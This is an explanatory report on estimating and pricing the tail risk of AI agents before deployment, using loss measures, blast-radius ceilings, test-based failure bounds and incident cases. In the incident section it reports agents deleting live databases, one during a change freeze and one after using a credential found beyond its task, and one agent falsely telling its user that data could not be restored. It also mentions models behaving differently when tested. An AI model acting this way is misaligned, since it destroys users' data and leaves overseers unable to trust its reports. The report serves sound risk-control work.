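# Pricing the tail risk of AI agents before they are deployed

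## The decision to put an AI agent to work and what pricing its risk means

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with little or no human review of each step. Businesses and public bodies use agents to handle customer requests, change records, write software and move money. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work and answers for what it does. The deployer must decide how much authority to give the agent before anyone knows what the agent's failures will cost.

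Most of an AI agent's failures are small, but a few could be very large. Tail risk is the risk of rare, very costly outcomes. Pricing it means putting a money figure on those outcomes before deployment, so the deployer can compare it with what the agent will save or earn.

The calculations use two units, sessions and consequential actions. A session, which some papers call an episode, is one bounded run of an agent on one task. A consequential action is a step that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message. Looking up a customer's order is a step but not a consequential action.

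### What the deployer decides before the agent goes live

The deployer chooses the agent's tools and credentials. A credential is a key or token that lets software into a system, and the agent can do whatever the credential permits, even if nobody intended it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, states that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. In one of its scenarios, a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at the start. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments. The blast radius of an agent's action is everything the action could damage before someone stops it, including money, records, systems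 and people.

The deployer also decides how much the agent may do without human approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists four arrangements. A person may approve every action, only significant steps such as any payment, or only critical ones such as a payment above a set amount. In the loosest arrangement, nobody approves the agent's actions, though someone may audit them later.

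Before Dayos, a software company in an IMDA case study, let an agent handle its internal IT tickets, it decided how much the agent could do for each type of request. It scored each type on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the tickets, without an engineer's approval. For another 30%, it proposes a fix for an engineer to approve. People handle the remaining 10%, which covers security changes and other high-severity work.

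IMDA holds that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, and advises them to settle in their contracts which obligations fall on outside suppliers. However, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that providers often disclaim consequential damages, meaning the knock-on losses that follow from a fault, and that existing cyber and software insurance mainly covers breaches, outages and professional errors. A deployer may therefore have to bear losses that neither its supplier nor its insurer will cover.

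Some of the loss may also fall on people who had no part in the decision. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* describes competing firms that weigh revenue against the costs of checking and computing and whatever liability they actually face. A price based only on what the deployer itself is likely to pay is too low by the amount that customers and strangers lose. To price the full risk, the deployer has to include those losses, even where no court would make it pay for them.

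### Expected loss, value at risk and expected shortfall

The standard measures can be defined using a hypothetical grocery chain that lets an agent order its stock. In most of 1,000 equally likely versions of the coming year, the agent makes no costly error.

| Possible years | Loss in each | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | $0 | No costly error |
| 90 | $10,000 | Duplicate orders that the chain sends back |
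| 8 | $200,000 | Fresh food that the chain cannot sell |
| 2 | $5,000,000 | Vastly oversized orders for every shop |

Expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 0.09 × $10,000 + 0.008 × $200,000 + 0.002 × $5,000,000, or $12,500 a year. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. By that definition, the ordering agent is exactly as risky as a faulty freezer that spoils $12,500 of food every year without fail, even though only the agent could bankrupt the chain.

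Value at risk is the smallest amount x for which the probability that the year's loss L exceeds x is no more than a chosen small probability *a*, written P(L > x) ≤ *a*. At 1%, the ordering agent's value at risk is $10,000, because the loss is larger in only 10 years out of 1,000. That is less than the agent's expected loss, and it would not change if the worst outcome cost $50 million instead of $5 million.

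Expected shortfall is the average loss within the worst stated share of outcomes:

ES(*a*) = (1/*a*) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from 0 to *a*.

The worst 1% here are the ten worst years, so the expected shortfall is (8 × $200,000 + 2 × $5,000,000) ÷ 10, or $1,160,000. Many papers call this measure conditional value at risk (CVaR) and label it by the percentage of outcomes it excludes, so CVaR95 is the average of the worst 5%.

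Value at risk has a further defect, which is that the figure for two agents together can exceed the sum of their separate figures. Suppose the chain runs two such agents whose failures are independent. Each has a value at risk of $10,000, but the chance that at least one of them loses $200,000 or more is about 2%, so the value at risk of the pair is $200,000. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reject value at risk as a basis for limits because of this defect. They work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, and they adapt the methods that banks use for loans. Expected shortfall avoids the problem, because for two agents together it is never more than the sum of the separate figures.

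A deployer can use expected shortfall to set a risk limit, the amount of tail loss it decides in advance to accept. If the chain sets its limit at $500,000 for the worst 1% of years, the ordering agent as it stands exceeds that limit.

### Estimates before deployment and costs counted afterwards

An estimate made before deployment covers future losses from one agent with one set of permissions. Incident records help with the estimate by revealing kinds of failure that the deployer might not have thought of and by giving some idea of scale, but they cannot replace it because they only cover losses that have already happened.

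There are too few cases to price the risk of AI agents. Xu and colleagues found no closed claim histories for them (records of claims that insurers have already settled), and took their dollar scale from 31 public cases. The consultancy BCG, citing the AI Incidents Database, reports that AI incidents rose 21% from 2024 to 2025. An incident count does not include the cost of each incident or the number of systems in use, so nobody can calculate a failure rate or a price from it.

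Even a long, accurate record can omit the outcome that contributes most to the expected loss. In the example, the $5 million outcome accounts for $10,000 of the $12,500 expected loss. If ten independent agents of this kind each ran for five years, there would still be about a 90% chance (0.998 to the power of 50) that none of them produced it. An estimate based on their records would then leave out four-fifths of the expected loss.

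Records also go out of date. Banerjee and Raju point out that the risk may change with the data, the model or the conditions of use. BCG warns that companies often give a successful agent more autonomy or new abilities without a full review, after which the old record describes a different system. Attackers also adapt, which makes old records less reliable. Nagaraj and Lee see this as a basic difference from lending, where past defaults help predict future ones as long as economic conditions stay the same. Another firm's record may not apply either. Xu and colleagues give the example of a model that is harmless in a test environment but catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow.

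Some harm is also irreversible, so learning from it does not help whoever suffered it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and could not reverse the change.

None of this makes the estimate reliable. Complex models can behave in ways their makers did not foresee, and the Australian Signals Directorate says this makes it hard to assess the security risks fully before deployment. Models may also behave differently during testing. Nagaraj and Lee call all their numbers illustrative and describe calibration to real deployments as an open problem.

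The six agencies conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Xu and colleagues would allow more than this if the agent has a defined role with a fixed type of task and bounded permissions. They would withhold ordinary insurance from open-ended agents until someone narrows the role. Both policies require at least a rough estimate of the risk. Even a deployer that wants to use agents only for low-risk tasks has to work out which tasks those are, and a task that looks harmless may involve giving the agent a credential that could be used to do harm.

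### Four things called a price

Accountants, insurers and engineers all speak of the price of a risk, and they mean different sums.

One result of pricing the risk is an expected cost that the deployer charges to the project. For the ordering agent, it is $12,500 a year. Banks do the same with loans, building the expected loss into the interest they charge and setting money aside for it.

An insurance premium is the price an outside party charges to take over part of the loss. Suppose the deployer bears the first $100,000 of losses each year, called the retention, and the policy pays the rest. The expected claim is then 0.008 × $100,000 + 0.002 × $4,900,000, or $10,600. The premium will normally be higher. In Xu and colleagues' formula, the insurer adds a percentage to the expected claim and then a share of the average claim in the worst 5% of cases. A deployer that buys this policy should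 charge the project only the $1,900 of expected loss that it keeps, because the premium already covers the rest.

The price of a risk can also mean the cost of the safeguards that make it acceptable. Suppose the chain can set its ordering system to refuse any oversized order, at a cost of $40,000 a year in staff time to handle genuine exceptions. This is a preventive control, a safeguard that makes an action impossible rather than detecting or repairing it. If it removes the $5 million outcome, expected loss falls by only $10,000, so on average the control costs more than it saves. But expected shortfall falls from $1,160,000 to $162,000, which is within the chain's limit of $500,000. The price of running this agent within the limit is therefore $40,000 a year, unless a cheaper safeguard has the same effect.

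Premiums cannot replace safeguards. When Xu and colleagues simulated insurance for agents, more accurate premiums did not change tail losses, because a premium only moves a loss to someone else. Tail losses fell when the system stopped or reviewed risky actions. On 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents, these controls cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. The researchers estimated dollar losses using rules they wrote with public incidents as a guide, so the direction of the result is easier to trust than its size.

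Finally, the deployer holds a reserve against losses above the expected level. To cover the average of its worst 1% of years, the chain would hold $1,147,500, which is $1,160,000 less the $12,500 it has already charged. The bank capital rule that Nagaraj and Lee describe would require almost $5 million, because it covers the loss that only one year in 1,000 exceeds. The money still belongs to the deployer, so the yearly cost is what it could have earned elsewhere. *Insuring Every Action (2026)* applies the idea to single actions. Each refund or payment uses up part of a fixed reserve, and the system blocks or escalates any action that needs more than what remains. A reserve cannot repair an irreversible harm such as a leak of private records.

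Xu and colleagues propose that automation is acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the sum of the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. A deployer with a risk limit must also stay within that limit.

### The refund agent

The refund agent is an invented example, and all its figures are assumptions. A retailer wants an agent to handle customers' refund requests. The agent would read each request, look up the order, decide whether to approve it, and send the money itself.

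| Fact | Figure |
|---|---|
| Sessions | 200,000 a year |
| Consequential actions in each session | 10 |
| Largest transfer the payment credential can send | $20,000 |
| Fastest rate at which it can send transfers | 30 a minute |
| Time before anyone notices an error | 40 minutes |
| Saving from the agent | $900,000 a year |

The two transfer figures are limits of the credential. They apply to any payment the agent makes, whatever the customer is owed.

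### The order of work

1. The deployer works out the worst the agent could do with its tools and credentials. This needs no probabilities, so it can come first.
2. It estimates how often harm will occur. The basic quantity is the per-step hazard, the probability that a single consequential action is harmful.
3. It combines frequencies with sizes of loss into a distribution, from which it can read the expected loss and the expected shortfall. Recoverability enters here: the probability that someone notices a harm in time and can undo it.
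4. It chooses safeguards and repeats the calculation with them in place, until the result is within the risk limit or the safeguards cost more than the agent is worth.
5. It asks insurers for an outside price, which may expose a loss that its own staff had left out.
6. People who did not make the estimate challenge it.
7. Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk decides, and records the reasons.
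8. The deployer reviews the decision as experience comes in, and again whenever the model, the tools or the permissions change.

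## Finding the worst an agent could do

The most that an AI agent can destroy depends on what its credentials permit, how fast it can act and how long it takes someone to stop it. A deployer can find all of this out before the agent handles any real cases, and use it to calculate a loss that the agent cannot exceed as long as those facts are right. The deployer does not have to predict how the agent will behave.

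Later estimates of expected loss also need the blast radius. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the expected harm from one agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm and the blast radius. Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan in a similar way, by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt lost on default and the amount outstanding. The blast radius corresponds to the amount outstanding. A bank can look that amount up in its accounts, but a deployer has to work out the blast radius for itself.

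### Four steps to a ceiling

1. List everything that the agent's credentials permit.
2. Follow each permission to the systems it reaches, and from there to whatever depends on those systems.
3. Sort the actions by whether anyone can undo them.
4. For each kind of action, multiply the largest possible size by the fastest possible rate by the longest time before someone stops the agent.

The list in step 1 covers everything the agent is able to do, regardless of its prompt, the text that tells it what to do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a warning in the prompt removes none of the agent's capabilities. These include its credentials, its network connections and any services that will act on its behalf. For the refund agent, one entry on the list is "transfers of up to $20,000", even if its prompt sets a lower limit. The list also includes permissions the agent has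 never used and any passwords or keys it could find on the machine where it runs.

In step 2, a permission often lets an agent affect more than the system that grants it. An agent that can edit a shared price list can change what customers pay in every shop that uses the list, even if it has no access to the shops' own systems. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how agents gain trust and permissions, describes methods that draw these links as a graph and count every resource the agent can reach.

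Some agents hand parts of their work to other agents, which extends the graph again. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a rule to contain this. Before deployment, the deployer gives each resource r a damage score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. It also gives each agent a ceiling, β_max. Every action uses up some of that ceiling, and β_consumed is the amount used so far. The resources still within reach are

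BR_max = R(S) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max − β_consumed},

where R(S) is everything the agent's permissions cover. An agent with a ceiling of 0.6 that has used 0.4 can touch only resources with a score of 0.2 or less, even if its permissions cover others. An agent can pass on no more than it has, so nothing further down the chain can reach a resource that was out of reach higher up. If an attacker takes over one of the helpers, the damage stays within that helper's permissions and remaining budget. The guarantee depends on the deployer's scores being right, and on software outside the agents that checks the budget before each action.

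Step 3 matters because later safeguards can repair only harm that can be undone. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if review cannot intercept an action before it happens, no amount of monitoring or repair can bring irreversible harm within a tail limit. The deployer should therefore mark irreversible actions as possibly needing a preventive control. For each of the other actions, it should write down who can reverse it, how, and how long they have. If nobody on the staff knows, the deployer should treat the action as irreversible.

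### The refund agent's ceiling

The refund agent can send 30 transfers a minute for 40 minutes before anyone notices, at up to $20,000 each:

30 × 40 × $20,000 = $24,000,000.

The agent would need more than 26 years to save that much. The retailer is considering a $500 cap on each transfer and an alarm that gets the agent stopped within 5 minutes.

| Limits in place | Transfers before the agent stops | Largest transfer | Ceiling |
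|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | $20,000 | $24,000,000 |
| 5-minute alarm | 150 | $20,000 | $3,000,000 |
| $500 cap | 1,200 | $500 | $600,000 |
| Both | 150 | $500 | $75,000 |

The retailer could also lower the agent's transfer limit. At 200,000 sessions a year, the agent starts a session about every two and a half minutes on average, but its credential allows 30 transfers a minute. A limit of three a minute would leave plenty of room for busy hours and cut every ceiling in the table to a tenth of its current value.

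These figures hold only if the payment system enforces the cap, the agent cannot change it, and whoever notices the error can switch off the credential at once. Each minute spent looking for someone who can switch it off adds as much as $600,000 to the loss without the cap and $15,000 with it.

The $75,000 ceiling applies only to failures that set off the alarm. If the agent wrongly paid out $500 in every session at its normal pace, it would lose about $274,000 a day, and an alarm that detects sudden bursts of payments might never go off. A fixed daily limit on total payments, enforced by the payment system, would limit this loss as well.

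The table also leaves out harm that does not pass through the payment system. The agent looks up orders, so it can reach customers' names and addresses. The retailer can do the same multiplication for records instead of dollars, using the number of orders the agent can open in a minute.

Deployers can nest several limits around one agent. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes running the agent in an isolated process that can reach only some files and network addresses, with rate limits and spending caps on what it can do from there. Each layer can limit the damage from an error that gets past another. However, tighter limits make the agent less useful. With a $500 cap, the retailer's staff have to handle every larger refund themselves.

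### Damage that spreads from one system to another

The multiplication is enough for payments, because nobody can lose more on a transfer than the amount sent. The maximum loss is harder to work out for an action whose effects spread. A large website usually consists of many small programs, called services, that send requests to one another. Restarting one service can slow down or break others that rely on it. Engineers record which services rely on which in a dependency graph.

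Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, use a dependency graph to check the repairs that a language model proposes for a faulty website. Their system, GuardedAct, first tries each repair on a simulated copy of the services. It then calculates the blast radius of the repair:

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s|a), summed over every service s within three links of the one under repair.

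Here *a* is the repair, w(s) is the traffic that service *s* handles, on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s|a) is the estimated probability that the repair degrades the service. A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. The probability is the share of the simulated period for which the service is degraded. Cai and colleagues stop at three links because effects further away made up less than 2% of the degradation in a pilot study.

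Suppose a shop's checkout has a weight of 0.8 and its product search has a weight of 0.5. In a simulation, a repair affects checkout for half of the period and search for a fifth of it. The blast radius is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.5. This is only an estimate, because the probabilities come from a simulation. A deployer can get a ceiling by setting both probabilities to 1, which gives 1.3.

GuardedAct labels each repair as low, medium or high risk. Cai and colleagues set the boundaries using 50 past incidents, so that about a third of the incidents fall under each label. A label therefore shows only how risky a repair is relative to those incidents. If all 50 had been disastrous, the mildest third would still be labeled low risk.

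A second score determines whether the repair goes ahead without a person's approval:

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) ÷ B_max) × (1 − r(a)).

B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the same incident, and r(a) is a rating of how easily someone can undo that type of repair. A restart is rated 0.10 and a return to an earlier configuration 0.90. GuardedAct carries out the repair if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise refers it to a person. Because B(a) cannot exceed B_max, a return to an earlier configuration always scores at least 0.9 and goes ahead, however many services it would disrupt. A deployer that adopts the method should therefore add a fixed upper limit on B(a).

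Cai and colleagues tested the system on a standard imitation of a social network. They introduced five kinds of fault and ran 100 trials of each.

| Method | Trials in which the website recovered | Healthy services that the repair degraded |
|---|---|---|
| The model carries out any repair it proposes | 64.0% | 25.6% |
| The model chooses from five types of repair | 78.0% | 14.2% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% |

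More than half of the reduction in damage came from restricting the model to five types of repair, a restriction that requires no estimate of the blast radius. GuardedAct reduced the damage further, but it referred 35% of its actions to people, whereas the other two methods referred none. When Cai and colleagues raised the required score from 0.6 to 0.9, the harm rate fell below 2%, but people had to review 80% of the actions and only 65% of the trials ended in recovery.

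The results come from a single test application. The method also requires a complete dependency graph, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a fast-changing system may not have one. If the graph is missing a link, the method counts the damage that would spread along that link as zero.

### Working back from a ruinous loss

Reverse stress testing can reveal dangers that an analyst has not already identified. The analyst starts with a loss that would ruin the organisation and looks for ways it could happen. Banks have used the method for years. SAMA's *Reverse Stress Testing* (2011), a rule from the Saudi central bank, requires banks to work backward from an outcome that threatens their survival to the events that could cause it. In the UK, *Reverse stress testing* (2023) from the PRA, which supervises banks, requires firms to test their business plans to failure. The PRA also expects firms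 to consider changing their plans in response.

Other businesses can use the method too. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, gives the example of a company whose new suppliers deliver worse products, which damages its reputation and leads to more refunds and warranty claims. ICAEW warns that a business can fail well before its money runs out. For a deployer, the ruinous outcome might be losing a licence or its largest customer.

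Suppose a loss of $3 million would leave the retailer unable to pay its suppliers. Without any limits, the refund agent could send that much in five minutes, which is exactly how long the alarm allows it, so the alarm alone is not enough. With the $500 cap, the agent would need 200 minutes at full speed, so the alarm would have to fail, or everyone would have to ignore it, for more than three hours. A steady error of $500 in every session would take 11 days to reach $3 million. Someone might also raise the cap to clear a backlog of large refunds and forget to lower it.

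The retailer can investigate each of these possibilities before launch by finding out who can change the cap, who answers the alarm at night, and how soon its accounts would show a steady overpayment. In its rule, SAMA asks banks for the scenarios most likely to cause failure, but a deployer can list the causes first and estimate their probabilities later.

### Incidents in which an agent reached too far

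In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying out the agent. According to Fortune (2025), the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and a freeze on all changes was in force at the time. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had write access to the database. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it by hand. A deployer should therefore not rely on an agent's account of which actions are reversible. Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the company was introducing automatic separation of development and live databases.

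In April 2026 another coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that the company got its data back two days after the incident. The deletion took nine seconds, so even an alarm five minutes later would have come too late. When a single action can destroy everything, the maximum loss does not depend on how fast the agent acts or how long it runs. It is the value of the whole database plus the cost of doing without it.

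According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. A map based on the agent's task would have shown no path from there to the live data, but the agent found a credential on the user's machine and used it. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives an explanation from Railway, the company that hosted the database. The credential opened the customer's entire account. Railway offered narrower credentials, but its set-up process did not make the right choice obvious, and the easiest route led to "more access than the work required".

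The PocketOS case also shows why a deployer should check reversibility separately for each route to an action. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to software requests. PocketOS at first believed that its backups were gone too, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway had initially indicated that it could not recover them. The eventual recovery limited the loss, but PocketOS could not have counted on it when deciding what the agent might do.

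The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which relies on the developer's own Reddit post, describes a smaller case from July 2026. A coding agent was repairing the database of a personal project and used a tool that needs a disposable copy of the database. The agent gave the tool the live database instead, and the tool deleted all 22 tables. The developer, who had given the agent access to the live database, later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. As with PocketOS, nothing enforced the separation between the test system and the real one.

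In December 2025 part of Amazon's cloud business had an outage. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relayed claims by Amazon employees, first published in the Financial Times, that the company's AI tools were at the centre of the disruption. Amazon disputed this. It blamed a misconfigured role and said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Engadget also quoted Amazon as saying that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". Whichever account is right, a blast-radius map would have to include those permissions, because they allow the same damage whether a person or an agent uses them.

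A deployer can avoid some of these surprises by testing its map. Staff may remember what they intended a credential to do, but the deployer can confirm what it allows only by testing it on the systems that accept it. The tests should cover every such system, including the live versions of systems that the agent is supposed to see only as copies. The deployer should also try to restore a deleted record before marking deletion as reversible.

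### Why an enormous worst case is still useful

Worst-case analysis is useful for comparing permissions with one another, even though almost any agent with access to money or live data could do enormous damage. The analysis would rule out every useful agent if the deployer treated the worst case as a forecast, or rejected every agent whose worst case looked frightening.

If the refund agent could also issue $50 vouchers at the same speed, the ceiling for vouchers would be $60,000, compared with $24 million for transfers. The retailer should then restrict transfers first. That order would hold even if all its estimates of speed and time were too high by a factor of ten, because the error would affect both figures equally.

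Ceilings also show which limit reduces the potential loss most. The $500 cap divides the refund agent's ceiling by 40 and the alarm divides it by 8, whichever the retailer adds first, but the reduction in dollars depends on the order. The alarm removes $21 million from the ceiling if there is no cap, but only $525,000 if the cap is already in place, so a retailer that relied on the first figure would overestimate what the alarm adds to the cap.

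When the ceiling on an agent's losses is low, a company can come close to deciding whether to deploy it without estimating any probabilities. With both limits in place, the refund agent would have to reach its $75,000 ceiling 12 times a year to wipe out its $900,000 saving. The retailer therefore doesn't need to know whether a burst of false payments will happen once in ten years or once in a hundred, though it would still need a separate limit for slow errors that the alarm might miss.

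If the worst case is still intolerable, the deployer can remove the permission or require a person to approve each use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an account of a year of internal agent deployments in which broad permissions turned small mistakes into large ones, but overly narrow permissions left agents making decisions without all the facts. It therefore recommends separating permission to read from permission to change. An agent investigating a failed software release can read the logs and settings freely, but any deletion or new release must pass a separate check. Free read access does not suit confidential records, because an agent can expose them by reading them and passing them on.

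The ceiling is not enough to determine whether a limit is worth its cost. The $500 cap gives the retailer's staff more refunds to process every year, whether or not the agent ever fails, and its yearly value depends on how often the agent would otherwise send large sums by mistake.

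## Estimating how often rare failures will happen

A deployer can estimate how often an agent will do harm by running it on test cases that put no real money or records at risk. If harm is rare, most sets of tests will contain no example of it. A set with no harmful results still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit stays high until the number of tests approaches the number of sessions the agent will run.

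### What a clean set of tests proves

Suppose that a share p of sessions end in harm, and that each test is an independent random draw from the sessions the agent will face in use. The chance that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n.

If an agent passes all n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because an agent with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The true rate may be far lower. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If the agent fails one test, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

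The refund agent will run 200,000 sessions a year, which gives these figures:

| Clean tests | Upper bound per session | Harmful sessions a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 10 |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 1 |

The retailer would need to test three years' worth of sessions, without a single failure, to show that the agent will cause harm no more than about once a year.

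The retailer could run fewer tests by concentrating on the requests most likely to go wrong, which is called importance sampling. Suppose 1% of requests concern a disputed delivery, and the retailer is sure that the agent can do harm only in those. To keep the overall rate to one session in 200,000, the retailer has to show that the agent fails in at most one disputed delivery in 2,000, which takes 6,000 tests without a failure. If the agent can also do harm in other requests, these tests will miss it.

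The tests must also be new to the agent. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for testing an agent together with the people who review its work. The procedure uses one set of cases to choose which of the agent's answers a person should check, then freezes that policy and tests it on cases that played no part in the choice. The retailer should do the same. If its staff rewrite the agent's prompt after a failed test and run the same tests again, a clean result shows only that they fixed the failures they had already seen.

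Chatrath and colleagues tested their procedure on 16 agent systems with 750 hospital audit cases, in which the agent had to answer a clinical question from a patient's records. A few hundred cases are enough to check a target like the 76% reliability used in one comparison, but not to estimate the rate of rare harm. Even an agent that got all 750 cases right could have an error rate of 0.4%, which would mean errors in 800 sessions a year at the refund agent's volume.

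The 3/n bound also fails if the tests resemble one another too closely. If the retailer writes 30 refund requests and has software produce 100 variations of each, it has 3,000 tests but perhaps little more evidence than 30 would give.

### From single actions to whole sessions

A deployer can also work out the failure rate of a session from the per-step hazard, h. Suppose that every consequential action has the same hazard and that harmful actions occur independently. The probability that one action is harmless is 1 − h, and the probability that all T actions in a session are harmless is (1 − h)^T. The probability of harm in the session is therefore

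1 − (1 − h)^T.

With h = 0.0001 and the refund agent's 10 actions, the probability that a session is harmful is 1 − 0.9999^10, or about 0.1%. A hazard of one in 10,000 actions produces about 200 harmful sessions a year. To reduce that to one a year, the hazard would have to be one in two million actions.

Under this formula, doubling the number of actions, T, multiplies the probability by 1 + (1 − h)^T, which is always below 2. Nagaraj and Lee, who use the formula, state that doubling T raises the probability more than proportionally when h is small, but the increase is slightly less than proportional. For the refund agent, going from 10 actions to 20 multiplies the probability by 1.999. With a hazard of 10%, the same change would raise the probability only from 65% to 88%. Risk could grow faster than the number of actions if the hazard rose during a session, for example because the agent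 based later steps on an early mistake, but the formula assumes a constant hazard.

The hazard may also differ between sessions. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, an attack raises the hazard of financial harm from 0.4% to 18% per action, and attackers reach 3% of sessions. Over 12 actions, the formula gives a 4.7% chance of harm in an ordinary session and a 91% chance in an attacked one, or 7.3% overall. A deployer that put the average hazard of 0.93% into the formula would get 10.6%. The average overstates the number of harmful sessions because harmful actions cluster, with about two in each attacked session, and it doesn't show how bad those sessions are.

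Counting actions instead of sessions does not give a tighter limit on the failure rate from the same tests. The retailer's 3,000 clean sessions contain 30,000 clean actions, which limit h to 0.0001, and the formula converts that back to 0.1% per session.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A pass-or-fail test does not record how close the agent came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that information to forecast failures too rare to appear in the tests. They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tails of many different distributions have similar shapes, so a tester can estimate the shape from the highest values observed and extend it. The method has five steps:

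1. For each test query, find the probability p that the model's answer will be harmful. The tester can run the query many times, or read the probability of a particular harmful answer from the model itself.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Higher scores mean greater risk.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate S(ψ), the share of all queries that would score higher. In a set of 1,000 queries, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
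4. Fit a straight line to those ten points: log S(ψ) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment. Read off the score and convert it back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the retailer scores 1,000 refund requests by the probability that the agent pays a false claim. The probability is 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest request and 1 in a million for the tenth riskiest, and the requests in between lie along a line.

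| Share of requests at least this risky | Probability of paying a false claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Tests |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Tests |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 200,000 | 2.7% | Forecast |

The forecast gives the riskiest request in a year a 2.7% chance of producing a false payment. Adding up the probabilities along the line for all 200,000 requests gives about 0.23 false payments a year, or one every little over four years. If the retailer had recorded only that none of the 1,000 tests produced a false payment, it could have concluded only that there would probably be fewer than 600 a year.

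Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers fitted the line to sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the results for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

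| Quantity forecast | Average error of the line | Average error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of harm for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer when each query runs once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50. With an error that large, the riskiest request in the retailer's example could have anywhere from a 0.05% chance of a false payment to near certainty. 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 2,000 on average. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they falsely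 reassure the deployer.

The method did better in a test without attackers, which is closer to the refund agent's ordinary work. Jones and colleagues gave a model different standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer would increase its power or keep it running. They forecast the model's highest probability of choosing such an answer. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve.

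A deployer may find the scores hard to obtain. Most of the experiments used the probability of one exact sentence, which the researchers could calculate quickly because they had access to the model's internal probabilities. A deployer without that access has to run each query many times, and a probability of one in a million takes millions of runs to measure. An agent's session is even harder to score because many different sequences of steps can lead to harm.

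### Training a model so that its failures are easier to forecast

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses why these forecasts miss. Part of the error is chance, because the ten highest scores vary from one sample to the next. If the tail is curved, a straight line will also end up too high or too low. The forecast can be far too low if deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the test set happens to lack. Importance sampling could find such inputs, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it deliberately causes many failures, which may be dangerous even during testing.

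They propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. In each round of training, they randomly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a larger set that represents deployment. They fit the line to the test set and measure how far its forecast is from the highest scores in the larger set. They then adjust the model to reduce the squared error.

Training of this kind can improve the forecast by making the model more dangerous. In one trial with a language model that was supposed to keep a password secret, training reduced the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of leaking the password from about 0.11 to over 0.5. In their main experiments, the researchers therefore let each task's score influence the training only in the direction that would lower that task's risk.

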